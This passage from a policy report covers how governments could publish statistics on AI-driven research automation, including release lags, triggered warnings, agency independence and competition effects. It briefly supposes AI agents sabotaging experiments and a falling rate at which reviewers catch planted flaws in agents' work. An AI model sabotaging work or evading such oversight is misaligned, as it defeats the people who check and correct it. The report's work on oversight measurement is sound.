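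| Federal Reserve discount-window loans | 24 to 27 months | Borrower, amount, interest rate and collateral |
| Federal Reserve policy meeting transcripts | About five to six years | What each participant said |

The Federal Reserve's discount window lends to banks that need cash. Borrowing from it can look like a sign of trouble, so a bank may avoid it if depositors or rivals will soon find out. Section 11 of the Federal Reserve Act therefore delays disclosure until the last day of the eighth quarter after the quarter of the loan. A loan made on January 2, 2027 stays confidential until March 31, 2029, almost 27 months later, while one made on March 31, 2027 stays confidential for exactly two years. The Federal Reserve publishes the details of individual loans each quarter in its *Quarterly Transaction Data*. A bill in a January 2025 U.S. House committee report would have cut the delay from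 eight quarters to four.

The Federal Reserve also publishes its total lending every week, two years before it names the borrowers. An AI series could work the same way, with pooled figures after a few months and company figures after several years. The later release would let researchers check the earlier averages. It would also let readers convert any old index numbers into dollars and subtract companies' figures from old totals. A government would therefore have to decide whether to publish company figures, and tell the companies, before collecting anything.

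The Federal Reserve's *What are the Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee?* explains that waiting five years to publish transcripts helps participants in policy meetings speak candidly, and that the Bank of England waits eight years and the Bank of Japan ten. The Kansas City Fed's *A Corollary of Accountability* points out that the Fed releases a whole calendar year at a time, so many transcripts come out close to six years after the meeting. Axios' *New 2020 transcripts show Fed's pandemic response* (2026) covered one such release in January, when the discussions from the start of 2020 were six years old and those from December 2020 about five.

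Investment managers get much less protection. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule for Form 13F, they must report their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. A manager who buys a stock on January 2 and still holds it on March 31 can keep it private until May 15, about four and a half months. If they sell before March 31, the purchase never appears in a filing. A quarterly AI survey that covered only a single day would have the same gap, so it should cover the whole quarter.

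The rules for reporting national security orders are the closest to what an AI series would need, because they combine delay with bands. The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 lets a company choose among several formats, and it can use narrower bands if it waits longer. To report foreign-intelligence orders separately from national security letters, which are FBI demands for customer records, a company must use bands of 500 or 1,000 and leave out orders from the latest 180 days. To use bands of 100, it must combine all types of order and report on a year that ended at least a year ago.

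In the first of these formats, a company that receives its first order for a new product or service must also leave orders for it out of the report for 540 days. Otherwise a suspect might infer from a change in the numbers that the government could now monitor a service it previously couldn't. An AI agency might want a similar rule for new capabilities, such as the first case of AI systems running a whole line of research on their own. But the public has a much stronger reason to know about that than about the monitoring of another app. Officials should apply the longer wait only to technical details, and report the existence of a new capability on the normal schedule.

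### Delay does not stop people from changing their behavior

In 1993, the Federal Reserve's policymakers learned that transcripts of their meetings would become public after five years. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that the policymakers then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman's interest-rate proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used text analysis to compare less experienced members, who had more to prove, with veterans. They found that the less experienced members conformed more but also prepared better, and that the benefit of better preparation seemed to outweigh the harm from conformity.

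Publishing transcripts reduced candor even with a five-year lag. Pooled AI statistics would expose individuals far less than transcripts do, so the effect should be smaller for most series. It could still matter for statistics on AI use in high-stakes decisions, which depend on managers admitting how much they relied on a machine. For those statistics, a promise never to publish individual answers would encourage honesty more than a long delay would.

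Companies also use any right to ask for extra time. Form 13F lets managers request a longer delay for particular holdings. *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) found that managers used these delays to hide their most informative positions, which went on to perform better than the funds' other holdings for up to a year. If AI developers could ask for extra delay for individual figures, they would probably do the same, and the public series would lose its most revealing numbers.

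### Three rules and a sudden acceleration

Anthropic's recent progress offers a real case for testing possible release rules. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that, since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. It published these results on November 5, 2026, a week after its access ended but about 13 months after the faster growth began.

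**A fixed lag** delays every figure by the same amount of time. It is easy to explain, and it prevents anyone from moving a release to before or after an election. But it can mislead readers when a trend changes. Suppose a measure doubles every seven months until October 2025 and every three and a half months after that. With a 12-month lag, the newest figure in October 2026 describes October 2025, just before the change. A reader who corrects for the lag using the old trend would multiply that figure by 3.3, but the measure has grown 10.8-fold, so the corrected estimate is still too low by a factor of 3.3.

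With a three-month lag, the newest figure in October 2026 would describe July. It would include nine months of faster growth, so readers could see that the trend was changing. Readers can correct for delay while a trend is steady, so the main drawback of a long lag is that they find out late when the trend changes.

The harm from waiting grows quickly if the acceleration continues, because each halving of the doubling time squares the lag factor. For a 12-month lag, the factor is 3.3 if the doubling time is seven months, 10.8 if it is three and a half months, and 116 if it is a month and three-quarters. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that AI may have to speed up researchers' work about tenfold to double overall progress, and argues that the speed-up could compound as models improve. IFP's most worrying scenarios include large jumps in capability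 every week or even every day. No quarterly statistic could keep up with that, whatever its lag, so officials would have to rely on direct access to the companies.

**A different lag for each series** lets the delay match how long that information stays sensitive. The suggestions below are judgements. They assume that all data except incident data are collected quarterly, and that the data are pooled using methods suited to so few companies.

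| Series | Lag after the period ends | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI-led work | 3 months | Can show an acceleration early |
| Catch rate for planted flaws | 3 months | Shows whether oversight is keeping up |
| Compute efficiency | 3 to 6 months | Rivals already know the rough trend |
| Inference spending compared with salaries; capital share | 6 months | Could hint at hiring and buying plans |
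| Subversion incidents | 6 months, once a year | Companies need time to fix weaknesses |
| Internal inference as a share of computing power | 12 months | Large training runs can show up in it |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | 12 months | May reveal strategy while it is still current |

If AI-led work had grown across the whole industry as it did at Anthropic in 2026, the low first-quarter figure would have come out at the end of June under this schedule, and the much higher third-quarter figure at the end of December. With a uniform 12-month lag, the same two figures would come out in March and September 2027.

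Companies would have an incentive to argue that their most informative figures belong in the group published after a longer delay. Legislators could limit this by setting a maximum delay for every series, perhaps 12 months. Patent offices generally publish applications after 18 months, which is too long for most of these series.

**A triggered release** follows a specified event. METR already does this for time horizons, publishing an estimate it is confident in once the model is public. A product launch would be a poor trigger for a government series because everyone knows which company launched the model, so anonymity would be hard to preserve. The company would also control the publication date, and if it kept its best model for internal use, the figures might never be published.

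A model's capabilities would be a better trigger for early publication than its launch. According to Fist and colleagues, the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models that have shown, without prompting, that they can materially speed up or automate AI research. A government could publish its pooled figures early when it receives such a report.

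But people can disagree about whether such a threshold has been met. Cotra describes one in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes two, and other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. This became public in November, almost four months after mid-July.

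The Federal Reserve Act shows how to limit the damage when the event that triggers publication is late or disputed. The Fed must publish the names of borrowers from an emergency lending program one year after the program ends. If officials leave a dormant program open, the law treats it as ended two years after its last loan, so the names come out within three years of that loan. The chair may publish them earlier if doing so would serve the public interest and not harm the program, but cannot delay publication under the same provision.

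An AI series should have the same one-way rule. Each figure would have a fixed deadline for publication, and a trigger could only bring it forward. To avoid disputes about causes, the trigger should be a simple change in the data, such as a rise of ten percentage points within two quarters in the share of AI-led work.

### A warning without numbers

When the trigger fires, officials may need weeks to check the figures and test whether they are safe to publish. In the meantime, they could issue a short statement: "AI systems are taking over research work faster than in any earlier period. Figures will follow by December 31." Similarly, Britain has published its terrorism threat level since 2006 as a single word, such as "substantial" or "severe", without the intelligence behind it. METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that an evaluator can publish a serious conclusion even when a company will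 not let it print most of the evidence.

People would have to trust officials about a warning like this without seeing the data, and too many false alarms would soon make such warnings worthless. Publishing the criteria in advance would help, and it would also let readers infer that the measure had stayed below the threshold in any quarter without a warning.

The hardest choice is whether to apply the criteria to the pooled figure or to each company's own. Anthropic's figures alone would have met the ten-point rule by August 2026, about three months before METR published its assessment. But if four other developers' figures had not changed, the average across all five would have risen by only about 5 points, too little to trigger a warning. Since one company can accelerate by itself, officials should check each confidential figure and issue the warning if any company meets the criteria. They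 would not name the company, but with so few developers, readers would often guess correctly.

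## Running the release as a statistical agency would

The officials who compile a series on AI R&D automation would know every developer's figures months before the public saw an average. They could leak a figure to a rival, let a friend trade on it, or hold back an embarrassing number until after an election. Statistical agencies face the same temptations with jobs and inflation data, and their rules remove most of the opportunities. Many of these rules would also work for AI. The comparison is weaker where the office that receives developers' reports also wants to act on them, and it depends on a level of political independence that US agencies have found harder to keep since 2025.

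### The rules behind an official figure

The UN General Assembly endorsed ten Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics in 2014. The sixth requires that data an agency collects about a person or company be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". The principles are not legally binding, so each country needs a law to back them.

The American law is the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), which Congress passed in 2002 and later updated. When a federal statistical agency collects data under a CIPSEA pledge, officials may not use a company's answers to regulate, prosecute or otherwise affect that company. They may disclose identifiable answers for non-statistical purposes only if the company consents, and the answers are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. An employee or contractor who knowingly leaks such data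 faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000. California's SB 53 is much less protective, since officials may share an incident report with other agencies after weighing the risks.

Criminal penalties probably deter leaking documents better than they deter loose talk. Someone who has compiled the averages for two years knows roughly where each developer stands, and their most likely next employer is one of those developers. A waiting period before staff could take such jobs would help, but it would also make it harder for the unit to recruit.

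A calendar fixed in advance stops officials from choosing a convenient day to publish. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which produces US gross domestic product (GDP) figures, announces its release dates months ahead. BEA's *Release Schedule* puts the first estimate of GDP growth in the last quarter of 2026 at 8:30 a.m. on January 28, 2027. If the estimate didn't appear that morning, people expecting it would know that something had gone wrong.

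The 43-day government shutdown in 2025 disrupted the release calendar, and BEA's response is a good model. BEA (2026) announced new dates and combined its October and November reports on personal income and spending. It also explained that it would replace missing October prices with the average of September's and November's, so readers knew the method even if they disagreed with it.

Equal access means everyone gets the figures at the same minute. The White House budget office's 1985 directive on major economic indicators made an exception for the president, who could see the figures early through the Council of Economic Advisers. On June 1, 2018, about an hour before the monthly jobs report, President Trump tweeted that he was looking forward to seeing the numbers. Traders correctly took this as a hint that they were good. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) ended ministers'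 early access to its figures in 2017. An AI series should not give government leaders early access either, because a jump in AI-led research could move the shares of chipmakers and cloud companies. The developers that supply the data should also have to wait for the public release.

Agencies publish their methods and correct their figures openly. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports growth at an annual rate of 4.3 percent alongside the earlier estimate of 3.4 percent, and attributes the revision mainly to investment and consumer spending. An AI series would need revisions too. For example, a developer might discover in September that one of its agents had sabotaged an experiment in March.

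Revisions are riskier when there are few respondents. If only one of five developers amends its return, the difference between the old total and the new one is that developer's correction. Officials could reduce this risk by saving up corrections and publishing them together once a year.

Statisticians would also have nothing to check an AI series against. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates monthly employment from a sample of employers, then corrects the estimates each year against unemployment-insurance tax records, which cover nearly all employers. There is no comparable record of how much research AI systems do, so outside auditors with access to the companies' logs would have to check the figures instead.

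### The firing of the labor statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), who was in the second year of her four-year term. BLS had just published routine revisions showing 258,000 fewer new jobs in May and June than it had first reported, according to PBS. Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the figures. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation’s Data at Risk* (2025) points out that commissioners take no part in producing the estimates and see them only shortly before publication.

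Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that a year later there was still no evidence of manipulation. BLS had kept publishing bad news, including job losses in some months. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative critic of the agency, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a BLS economist since 2015, by 51 votes to 47. Hours earlier, BLS had released its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing.

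Keeping the commissioner away from the estimates seems to have protected the numbers. It did less to protect trust, since private economists worried about the agency's data after McEntarfer was fired, even though nobody had shown anything wrong with them. Neither a fixed term nor an open policy on revisions prevented her firing.

An AI series would be more fragile. BLS has published statistics for well over a century, and outsiders can compare its job counts with private payroll data. A new series about a handful of secretive companies would have no track record and no outside data to check it against. If a president fired its director after a quarter in which human oversight got worse, readers could not tell whether an improvement in the next quarter was real.

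The choice of department also matters. The FRONTIER bill would give AI incident reports to a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, which also contains BEA and the Census Bureau. According to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*, the department revised its scientific integrity policy on August 19, 2026, dropping a promise that officials would not suppress, delay or alter findings for political purposes.

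In June the department had also banned the Census Bureau from adding noise to its statistics to protect privacy. The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026) recounts complaints from data users that the order bypassed the usual public and expert review, and NPR reports that the ban delayed new estimates from a major household survey. The ban would do little harm to an AI series, since noise works badly with so few companies. But it shows that a department's political leaders can change its statisticians' methods through an internal order.

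A federal rule known as the Trust Regulation still offers some protection by requiring statistical agencies to produce data "free from undue influence and the appearance of undue influence". After McEntarfer's dismissal, the Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes the use of government data, argued that the rule gives career staff tools to defend their work. The rule covers recognized statistical agencies and units, which is a good reason to place an AI series in one of them instead of in a new safety office.

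Those agencies are short of staff. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that BLS's staff shrank by 20 percent in a year and that BEA had lost a quarter of its staff since 2019. But a series with five or so respondents would not need many people. Potok (2024), in *New Approaches to Characterize Industries*, notes that the Bureau of Justice Statistics ran on 52 employees and $42 million a year. Hiring a few people who understand both disclosure control and AI research may be harder than funding them.

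### Two series built from regulators' filings

Most official business statistics come from surveys that an agency designs for the purpose. Statistics on frontier AI might instead reuse reports that companies file with a regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) both publish long-running statistical series based on such reports.

| | SEC private fund statistics | CFTC Commitments of Traders |
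|---|---|---|
| Who files | Advisers to hedge funds, private equity funds and similar funds | Brokers, clearing firms and exchanges |
| What they report | Assets, borrowing, investors and other details of each fund | Daily positions of each large trader |
| How the agency pools it | Totals by type of fund, with some figures rounded or masked | Totals by type of trader, only for markets with at least 20 large traders |
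| Lag | Roughly six months or more after the quarter | Three days |
| Who uses it | Researchers, journalists and officials who monitor financial risk | Traders, farmers, commodity companies and researchers |
| How the regulator uses the filings | Examinations, investigations and monitoring of risk | Detecting manipulation and enforcing limits on positions |

The SEC series comes from Form PF, a confidential form that Congress called for after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators found they knew little about hedge funds. Rules the SEC adopted in 2011 require registered advisers with at least $150 million in private funds to file it. The largest hedge fund advisers report within 60 days of each quarter's end, while many smaller advisers report annually within 120 days. The SEC then cleans and pools filings from thousands of advisers. Readers wait a long time for the results, but they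 learn things that no single fund would willingly publish, such as how much hedge funds borrow as a group.

The CFTC series is far quicker. Each Friday afternoon the agency publishes traders' positions as of that Tuesday, in groups such as producers, swap dealers and money managers. A three-day delay is enough because positions change fast and each market has many large traders. The CFTC's predecessor began the series in 1962 with monthly figures, and it became weekly in 2000. An AI series could also start slowly, then speed up if officials found that no one could work out a company's figures from it.

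Neither example transfers directly. Four to seven frontier developers would fall far short of the CFTC's minimum of 20 traders. The SEC can mask a few figures without losing the overall picture, but an AI agency could not. Still, the SEC and CFTC series show that when the law keeps individual returns from the public, companies will keep filing and regulators can publish useful totals for years.

The CFTC also offers a useful example of revising categories. For years it counted swap dealers, often banks that hedge bets made by investors, as "commercial" traders alongside farmers and oil companies. This made it hard to see how much of the market consisted of financial investors. In 2009 the agency began publishing a more detailed breakdown, extended it back to 2006 and continued the old version. Readers could therefore distinguish changes in the market from changes in labeling.

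### When the regulator wants to act on the numbers

The SEC and CFTC keep the data confidential from the public, but they do not promise to use it only for statistics, and both can use a filing against the company it describes. An agency collecting data under CIPSEA does make that promise. Keeping it could be painful with AI, because the agency could not act against a company based on its filing.

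A developer might tell a statistical unit that the company's reviewers now catch 15 percent of planted flaws in AI agents' work, down from 60 percent a quarter earlier. The unit's staff would be among the few people outside the company who knew that its oversight was failing. If the unit had promised to use the data only for statistics, they could not warn even a safety regulator in the same building. But if they could, the developer would have a strong reason to run an easier test next time.

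In the early 1990s, Justice Department antitrust investigators wanted company data that the Energy Information Administration had collected for its statistics. The department's lawyers concluded that the agency had to hand it over because the agency's own statute did not protect the data well enough. Congress later passed the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), partly to close gaps like that one. If a promise to keep AI companies' data confidential appears only in a regulation or a cover letter, it might not stop investigators from obtaining the data.

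One answer is to have a separate unit collect the statistics on its own form. The US Department of Agriculture has a recognized statistical unit that surveys farmers about animal health, inside an agency that also regulates animal disease. A statistical unit inside an AI safety office could work similarly, with its own staff and computers and a legal bar on sharing identifiable answers. But developers would have to report twice, and if one gave the regulator a better figure than it gave the statisticians, the statisticians could not disclose the discrepancy.

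If the regulator copied its filings to the statistical unit, companies would not have to fill out a second form. The unit would send nothing identifiable back. The Census Bureau already receives tax records from the Internal Revenue Service on these terms, and tax officials cannot see a company's census answers. The same arrangement would suit incident reports and internal-use summaries, which California already collects and New York will start collecting in 2027. But developers write those documents knowing the regulator will read them, so the transfer cannot make developers more candid.

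Every law that governs the data has to allow the same sharing. Potok recounts that CIPSEA authorized the Census Bureau, BEA and BLS to share business data, including some that the Census Bureau gets from tax records, to improve economic statistics. Congress never changed the tax laws to allow this, and more than 20 years later the planned improvements had not happened. A federal AI unit that relied on state incident reports could have the same problem, because CIPSEA cannot by itself require California to share its files.

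Aviation offers a compromise. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes names and publishes what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration has agreed not to use these reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. An AI law could similarly send near misses to the statistical unit and still send serious incidents to the regulator.

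The legal duty to report a serious incident should stay with the developer, whatever it has told the statisticians. This reduces the danger of the statisticians staying silent but doesn't remove it, because a collapse in the catch rate is not an incident under any current law. Legislators could require developers to report such a collapse directly to the regulator. A one-way transfer is probably good enough for most of the series, but a statistics-only survey is worth the extra trouble for subjects that depend on candor, such as how far managers rely on AI in high-stakes research decisions.

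### What agencies already measure about AI

The number of official statistics on AI is growing quickly, but nearly all of them measure its use by ordinary businesses or its contribution to the economy. The most up to date come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI. Using the survey's data, Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that about 41 percent of companies with at least 250 employees were using AI by October 2026.

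The series already has one break and possibly two. Until November 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then asked about "any of its business functions", and the share of companies answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent, according to Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*. A reader who missed the new wording could mistake the increase for a rush to adopt AI. Since October 19, 2026, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", because an executive order replaced the older term throughout the executive branch. Some respondents may be unsure whether the new term includes the chatbots they use, which could affect their answers.

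Goldschlag finds that only about 10 to 15 percent of businesses respond to the survey and that suppression removes about 28 percent of its state-level figures. The larger Annual Business Survey provides more detail, but its results take about two years to be published, and it includes AI questions only in some years. Another annual survey was due to cover AI spending in 2025, but by mid-2026 the Census Bureau had released only that survey's 2023 results.

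The Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey is the closest to what a frontier series would need. Potok describes it as the main source on how much American companies spend on R&D and how many people they employ to do it. Developers' accountants should therefore know the form, which would make it easier to add the questions on automation spending that METR suggested. The results for AI developers would still need their own publication schedule and disclosure checks, because the survey covers businesses across the economy and a table of five developers would be a small and sensitive part of it.

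In June 2026, BEA's director announced that the bureau would publish experimental estimates of the size of the American AI economy that year, covering activities such as data center construction, algorithm development and energy use (Arora, 2026). The estimates do not appear to have come out by early December. A page on innovation that BEA updated after September 29 still lists them as planned for 2026.

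The work is hard because the national accounts have no line for AI. Federal Reserve economists, whose paper Axios covered, had to piece together spending on software, data centers, power and computing equipment. They estimated that this spending contributed about 0.73 percentage points of the economy's 2.1 percent annualized growth in the first quarter. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) examines how to measure AI production within the accounts, and ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* sets out a British approach. Such figures could show a boom in AI investment but not whether people or machines were doing the research.

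As of May 2026, the US Department of Labor was seeking voluntary data-sharing agreements with technology and Fortune 500 companies so that the Bureau of Labor Statistics could study whether AI was displacing workers or changing their jobs, according to The Conference Board's *The Department of Labor and AI Data Sharing*. The business group warns that companies with sensitive data may stay out, which would bias the results. One bill in Congress would have the department publish data that employers volunteer. Another would require employers to report layoffs, hiring and retraining due to AI, with public reports every quarter. Both bills concern AI's effects on jobs across the economy, so even full cooperation from the AI companies would not reveal how they divide research between people and AI agents.

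Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index built from AI providers' own usage records. Providers would count the text their models process, convert it to a common unit and combine it by industry and region before giving it to the government. Businesses would not have to fill out another form, but officials could not check the underlying records. The most interesting number for a frontier series would be each provider's use of its own models, and combining the data by industry could hide it in a total that includes thousands of other technology companies.

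### A release checklist

The order matters most in the first few steps, because a government cannot repair a broken promise of confidentiality, and it cannot convincingly choose a neutral method after seeing the results.

| Step | What officials do | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Put the permitted uses of the data, and penalties for leaks, into law | Another agency demands the files, or companies give evasive answers because they expect it to |
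| 2 | Place the series in a recognized statistical unit and keep its political head away from the estimates | A minister changes or blocks a figure |
| 3 | Publish definitions, forms and the policy on revisions before collecting anything | Officials choose a method that produces the result they want |
| 4 | Publish a year of release dates and times | Officials delay bad news until after an election |
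| 5 | Check returns against companies' records, using outside auditors | One false return distorts an average of five |
| 6 | Test each figure against earlier releases, companies' announcements and other governments' tables | Rivals work out a company's figure |
| 7 | Limit early access to the staff who need it and log each person who opens the file | Someone leaks or trades on the results, and nobody can trace it |
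| 8 | Release to everyone at once, with the period covered and the number of companies reporting | Insiders profit, or readers take an old figure for a current one |
| 9 | Keep ministers' comments out of the release and off the air until people have had time to read it | Political spin becomes the first account that the public hears |
| 10 | Publish corrections together once a year, beside the old figures | A correction exposes one company, or looks like tampering |
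| 11 | Run old and new definitions side by side before changing over | A new question looks like a jump in automation |

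## Judging harm to competition

Statistics on frontier AI could harm competition in two ways. A developer could lose an advantage because its rivals learned about its methods, spending or weaknesses. Or developers could use shared figures to compete less, leaving customers with higher prices or slower improvements. A figure can be harmless in one way and harmful in the other. For example, developers may already know roughly what their rivals charge large customers, but publishing exact prices could still help all of them charge more.

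### What rivals already know

IFP argues that rivals already understand the industry-level technical metrics. If so, publishing them would be unlikely to change who is ahead. AI companies also used to publish technical details routinely. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3's architecture, training method and data in detail, and in 2022 Google published scaling laws, which relate a model's capabilities to the computing power and data used to train it.

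Developers plausibly already know their rivals' compute efficiency, because researchers move between companies and developers can test each other's products. If rivals already know a figure, keeping it from the public doesn't protect any developer's lead.

The argument that rivals already know the information is weakest for the statistics that companies most want to protect. For each company's own automation, IFP relies on the public-interest argument instead, which implies that rivals might learn something. Its list of useful company figures includes computing power by task, which Chan and colleagues rate as highly sensitive. Outsiders can use a developer's data centers to estimate how many chips it has, but they probably can't tell how many run research agents. They have even less evidence of AI use in high-stakes decisions, which is also highly sensitive.

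Officials could test the claim before the first release by asking each developer, in confidence, to guess the pooled figure. Suppose five developers together spend three times as much on inference for research as on researchers' salaries. If their guesses range from 2.7 to 3.4, they would learn very little from the published ratio. If the guesses range from 1 to 8, some of them would learn a lot, and officials should wait longer before publishing. A company that wanted a delay could guess badly on purpose, so officials should give more weight to guesses that are accurate for several quarters in a row, which are hard to produce by luck.

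Competition may not suffer even when rivals learn something from the statistics. If a developer that has fallen behind learns that the others spend far more on research agents, and then catches up, customers gain a stronger competitor. Competition suffers if the leader expects to be copied and so invests less. Patent law provides the best large-scale evidence on whether that happens.

### When patent applications became public sooner

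Before the American Inventors Protection Act of 1999, the US patent office kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. The act required the office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, starting with those filed on November 29, 2000. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had written to the Senate to oppose the change, arguing that it would harm inventors and stifle new inventions.

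In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022) tested the law's effects on 316,563 US applications, each matched to a European application for the same invention. Since 1977, the European office had published applications after 18 months, so a change seen only in the US applications probably came from the new law. Over ten years, later patents cited the US patents 14.7 percent more often, and the early citations came 25 to 29 percent sooner.

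The law also seems to have reduced duplicated research. Hegde and colleagues found that moderately related inventions became more alike, by 12 percent at the middle of their similarity scale, while the most similar ones became 2.1 percent less alike. Both changes are consistent with inventors borrowing ideas from less closely related work and avoiding what others had already claimed.

Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020), in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication*, measured duplication more directly. They counted how often patent examiners objected to a later application because an earlier patent already covered the idea or made it obvious. They compared patents filed just before and just after the law took effect, American patents with their European twins, and changes over time between groups of patents. Earlier publication reduced duplicated claims by 2.9 to 14.3 percent.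 Lück and colleagues also explain why companies don't disclose early on their own. Companies might all gain if everyone disclosed, but nobody goes first because the others often have no reason to follow.

Hegde and colleagues found that companies raised their R&D investment by 4 percent when their patents came out about 16 months sooner than other companies'. They compare this to raising the US tax credit for R&D from 20 percent to at least 26 percent. This result is less certain than the citation results because it comes from comparing companies with different exposure to the law rather than from twins.

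An average gain can still leave some companies worse off. In *Mandatory corporate patent disclosures and innovation*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, Kim separated the benefit of reading others' scientific information from the harm of revealing one's own business strategy. More exposed companies responded by making their filings harder to understand. AI developers could similarly report in vague categories, which is another reason to settle definitions before collecting data.

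Some companies gained from their own disclosures. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that biomedical inventors licensed their inventions about 10 months sooner after the change, because potential buyers could find them earlier. Short-term investors also gained. IESE's *When patent disclosure attracts the wrong crowd* (2026) summarizes a study of 1,916 companies in which these investors bought shares before publication and sold them afterwards, especially when they could predict the disclosure. A fixed calendar for AI statistics would create the same opportunity, although a pooled figure gives less information about any one company's shares.

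The law let inventors keep an application secret if they gave up patent protection abroad. Relatively few did, with an average of 8.6 percent according to Hegde and colleagues, and up to 25 percent in some fields, such as electric circuits. Small American inventors, whom the law's opponents had worried about most, chose secrecy for only about 15 percent of the inventions they patented solely in the US, according to *How Tight Lipped are Inventors with IP?*. Earlier publication also increased citations most in the fields where inventors opted out most often. Apparently, the information companies most wanted to hide was also the most useful to others, and the same is probably true of AI.

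These studies have weaknesses. The patent-law blog Written Description (2018) questioned whether citations measure the spread of ideas, since examiners add some of them. It also questioned whether a fall in abandoned applications shows less duplicated research, since attorneys may only have changed how they write claims. Counting examiners' objections avoids part of the citation problem, but changes in how attorneys write claims could still distort the count.

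Patent publication is also only loosely comparable to publishing AI statistics. A patent application describes a method in enough detail for an expert to copy it. In return, once the patent is granted, its owner can claim royalties from anyone who used the invention between publication and grant. A developer that reports to a statistical office would get no such right, but the office would not publish the developer's methods either. Pooled statistics should therefore harm developers much less than patent publication does. They should also do much less to prevent duplicated research, because an industry average doesn't show which experiments failed. The main exception is incident data, since a table showing that monitors missed a certain kind of sabotage at several companies could help other companies look for it.

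The patent evidence makes it hard to argue that any disclosure to rivals will discourage research, but it does not show whether shared figures help companies coordinate.

### How published prices raised the cost of Danish concrete

In October 1993, Denmark's antitrust authority decided to publish the prices that individual companies charged for ready-mixed concrete. The companies had official price lists but gave customers large secret discounts. The authority thought buyers would bargain harder if they could see the discounts. It collected actual invoice prices from 18 production sites in three regions and published them about three months later.

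Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that the average price of the two grades of concrete covered rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent. The authority published the first figures on April 8, 1994, and prices around the city of Aarhus rose by 20 to 25 percent between April and July. Companies' prices there had previously differed from the average by up to 30 percent, but by the end of the period they were within 2 to 4 percent of it.

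Albaek and colleagues considered other explanations for the higher prices. Construction was recovering from a recession, but concrete production was still lower than in 1991, and even in the boom year of 1987 plants had used only about 41 percent of their capacity. Wages were flat, and cement, the main ingredient, got cheaper. The most likely explanation is that publication removed the reason to give secret discounts. A company offers a discount to win customers from rivals, but if the rivals can see the discount and match it, the company earns less on each sale without gaining customers.

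The evidence isn't conclusive. Albaek and colleagues had no data from regions where the authority did not publish prices, and the authority refused to give them prices from before 1994. But the authority stopped publishing in 1996, after concluding that the gap between actual and list prices had narrowed only because actual prices rose.

Two details are a problem for anyone planning official AI statistics. A three-month lag did not prevent the harm, and the government's involvement made the data trustworthy enough for rivals to act on. The companies probably could not have produced the figures themselves, because a trade association member that gives secret discounts has a strong incentive to lie about them.

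### Why pooled research data are less dangerous

The Danish figures showed each seller's price for a nearly identical product, so a company could see who had undercut it. An average share of research led by AI doesn't identify any company, and the share isn't something customers pay for. A government series should never include prices, discounts or contract terms, even in aggregate, because they don't help the public understand AI R&D automation.

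Developers could still coordinate on something other than price. They might each limit their research spending, without ever discussing it, because slower progress would be cheaper for all of them. Such restraint lasts only if the others notice when one company starts spending more, which pooled data can reveal. If four developers each spend $10 billion and one raises its spending to $14 billion, the published total rises from $40 billion to $44 billion. The other three can't tell which company spent more, but they know that one did and can respond by speeding up their own research.

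A longer lag makes such restraint harder to keep up. Suppose a developer earns $C$ a month while everyone holds back, $D$ while it alone breaks away, and $N$ once everyone is competing again. If the others take $L$ months to notice, and a dollar next month is worth $\delta$ dollars today, holding back pays only if

$$\delta^L\geq\frac{D-C}{D-N}.$$

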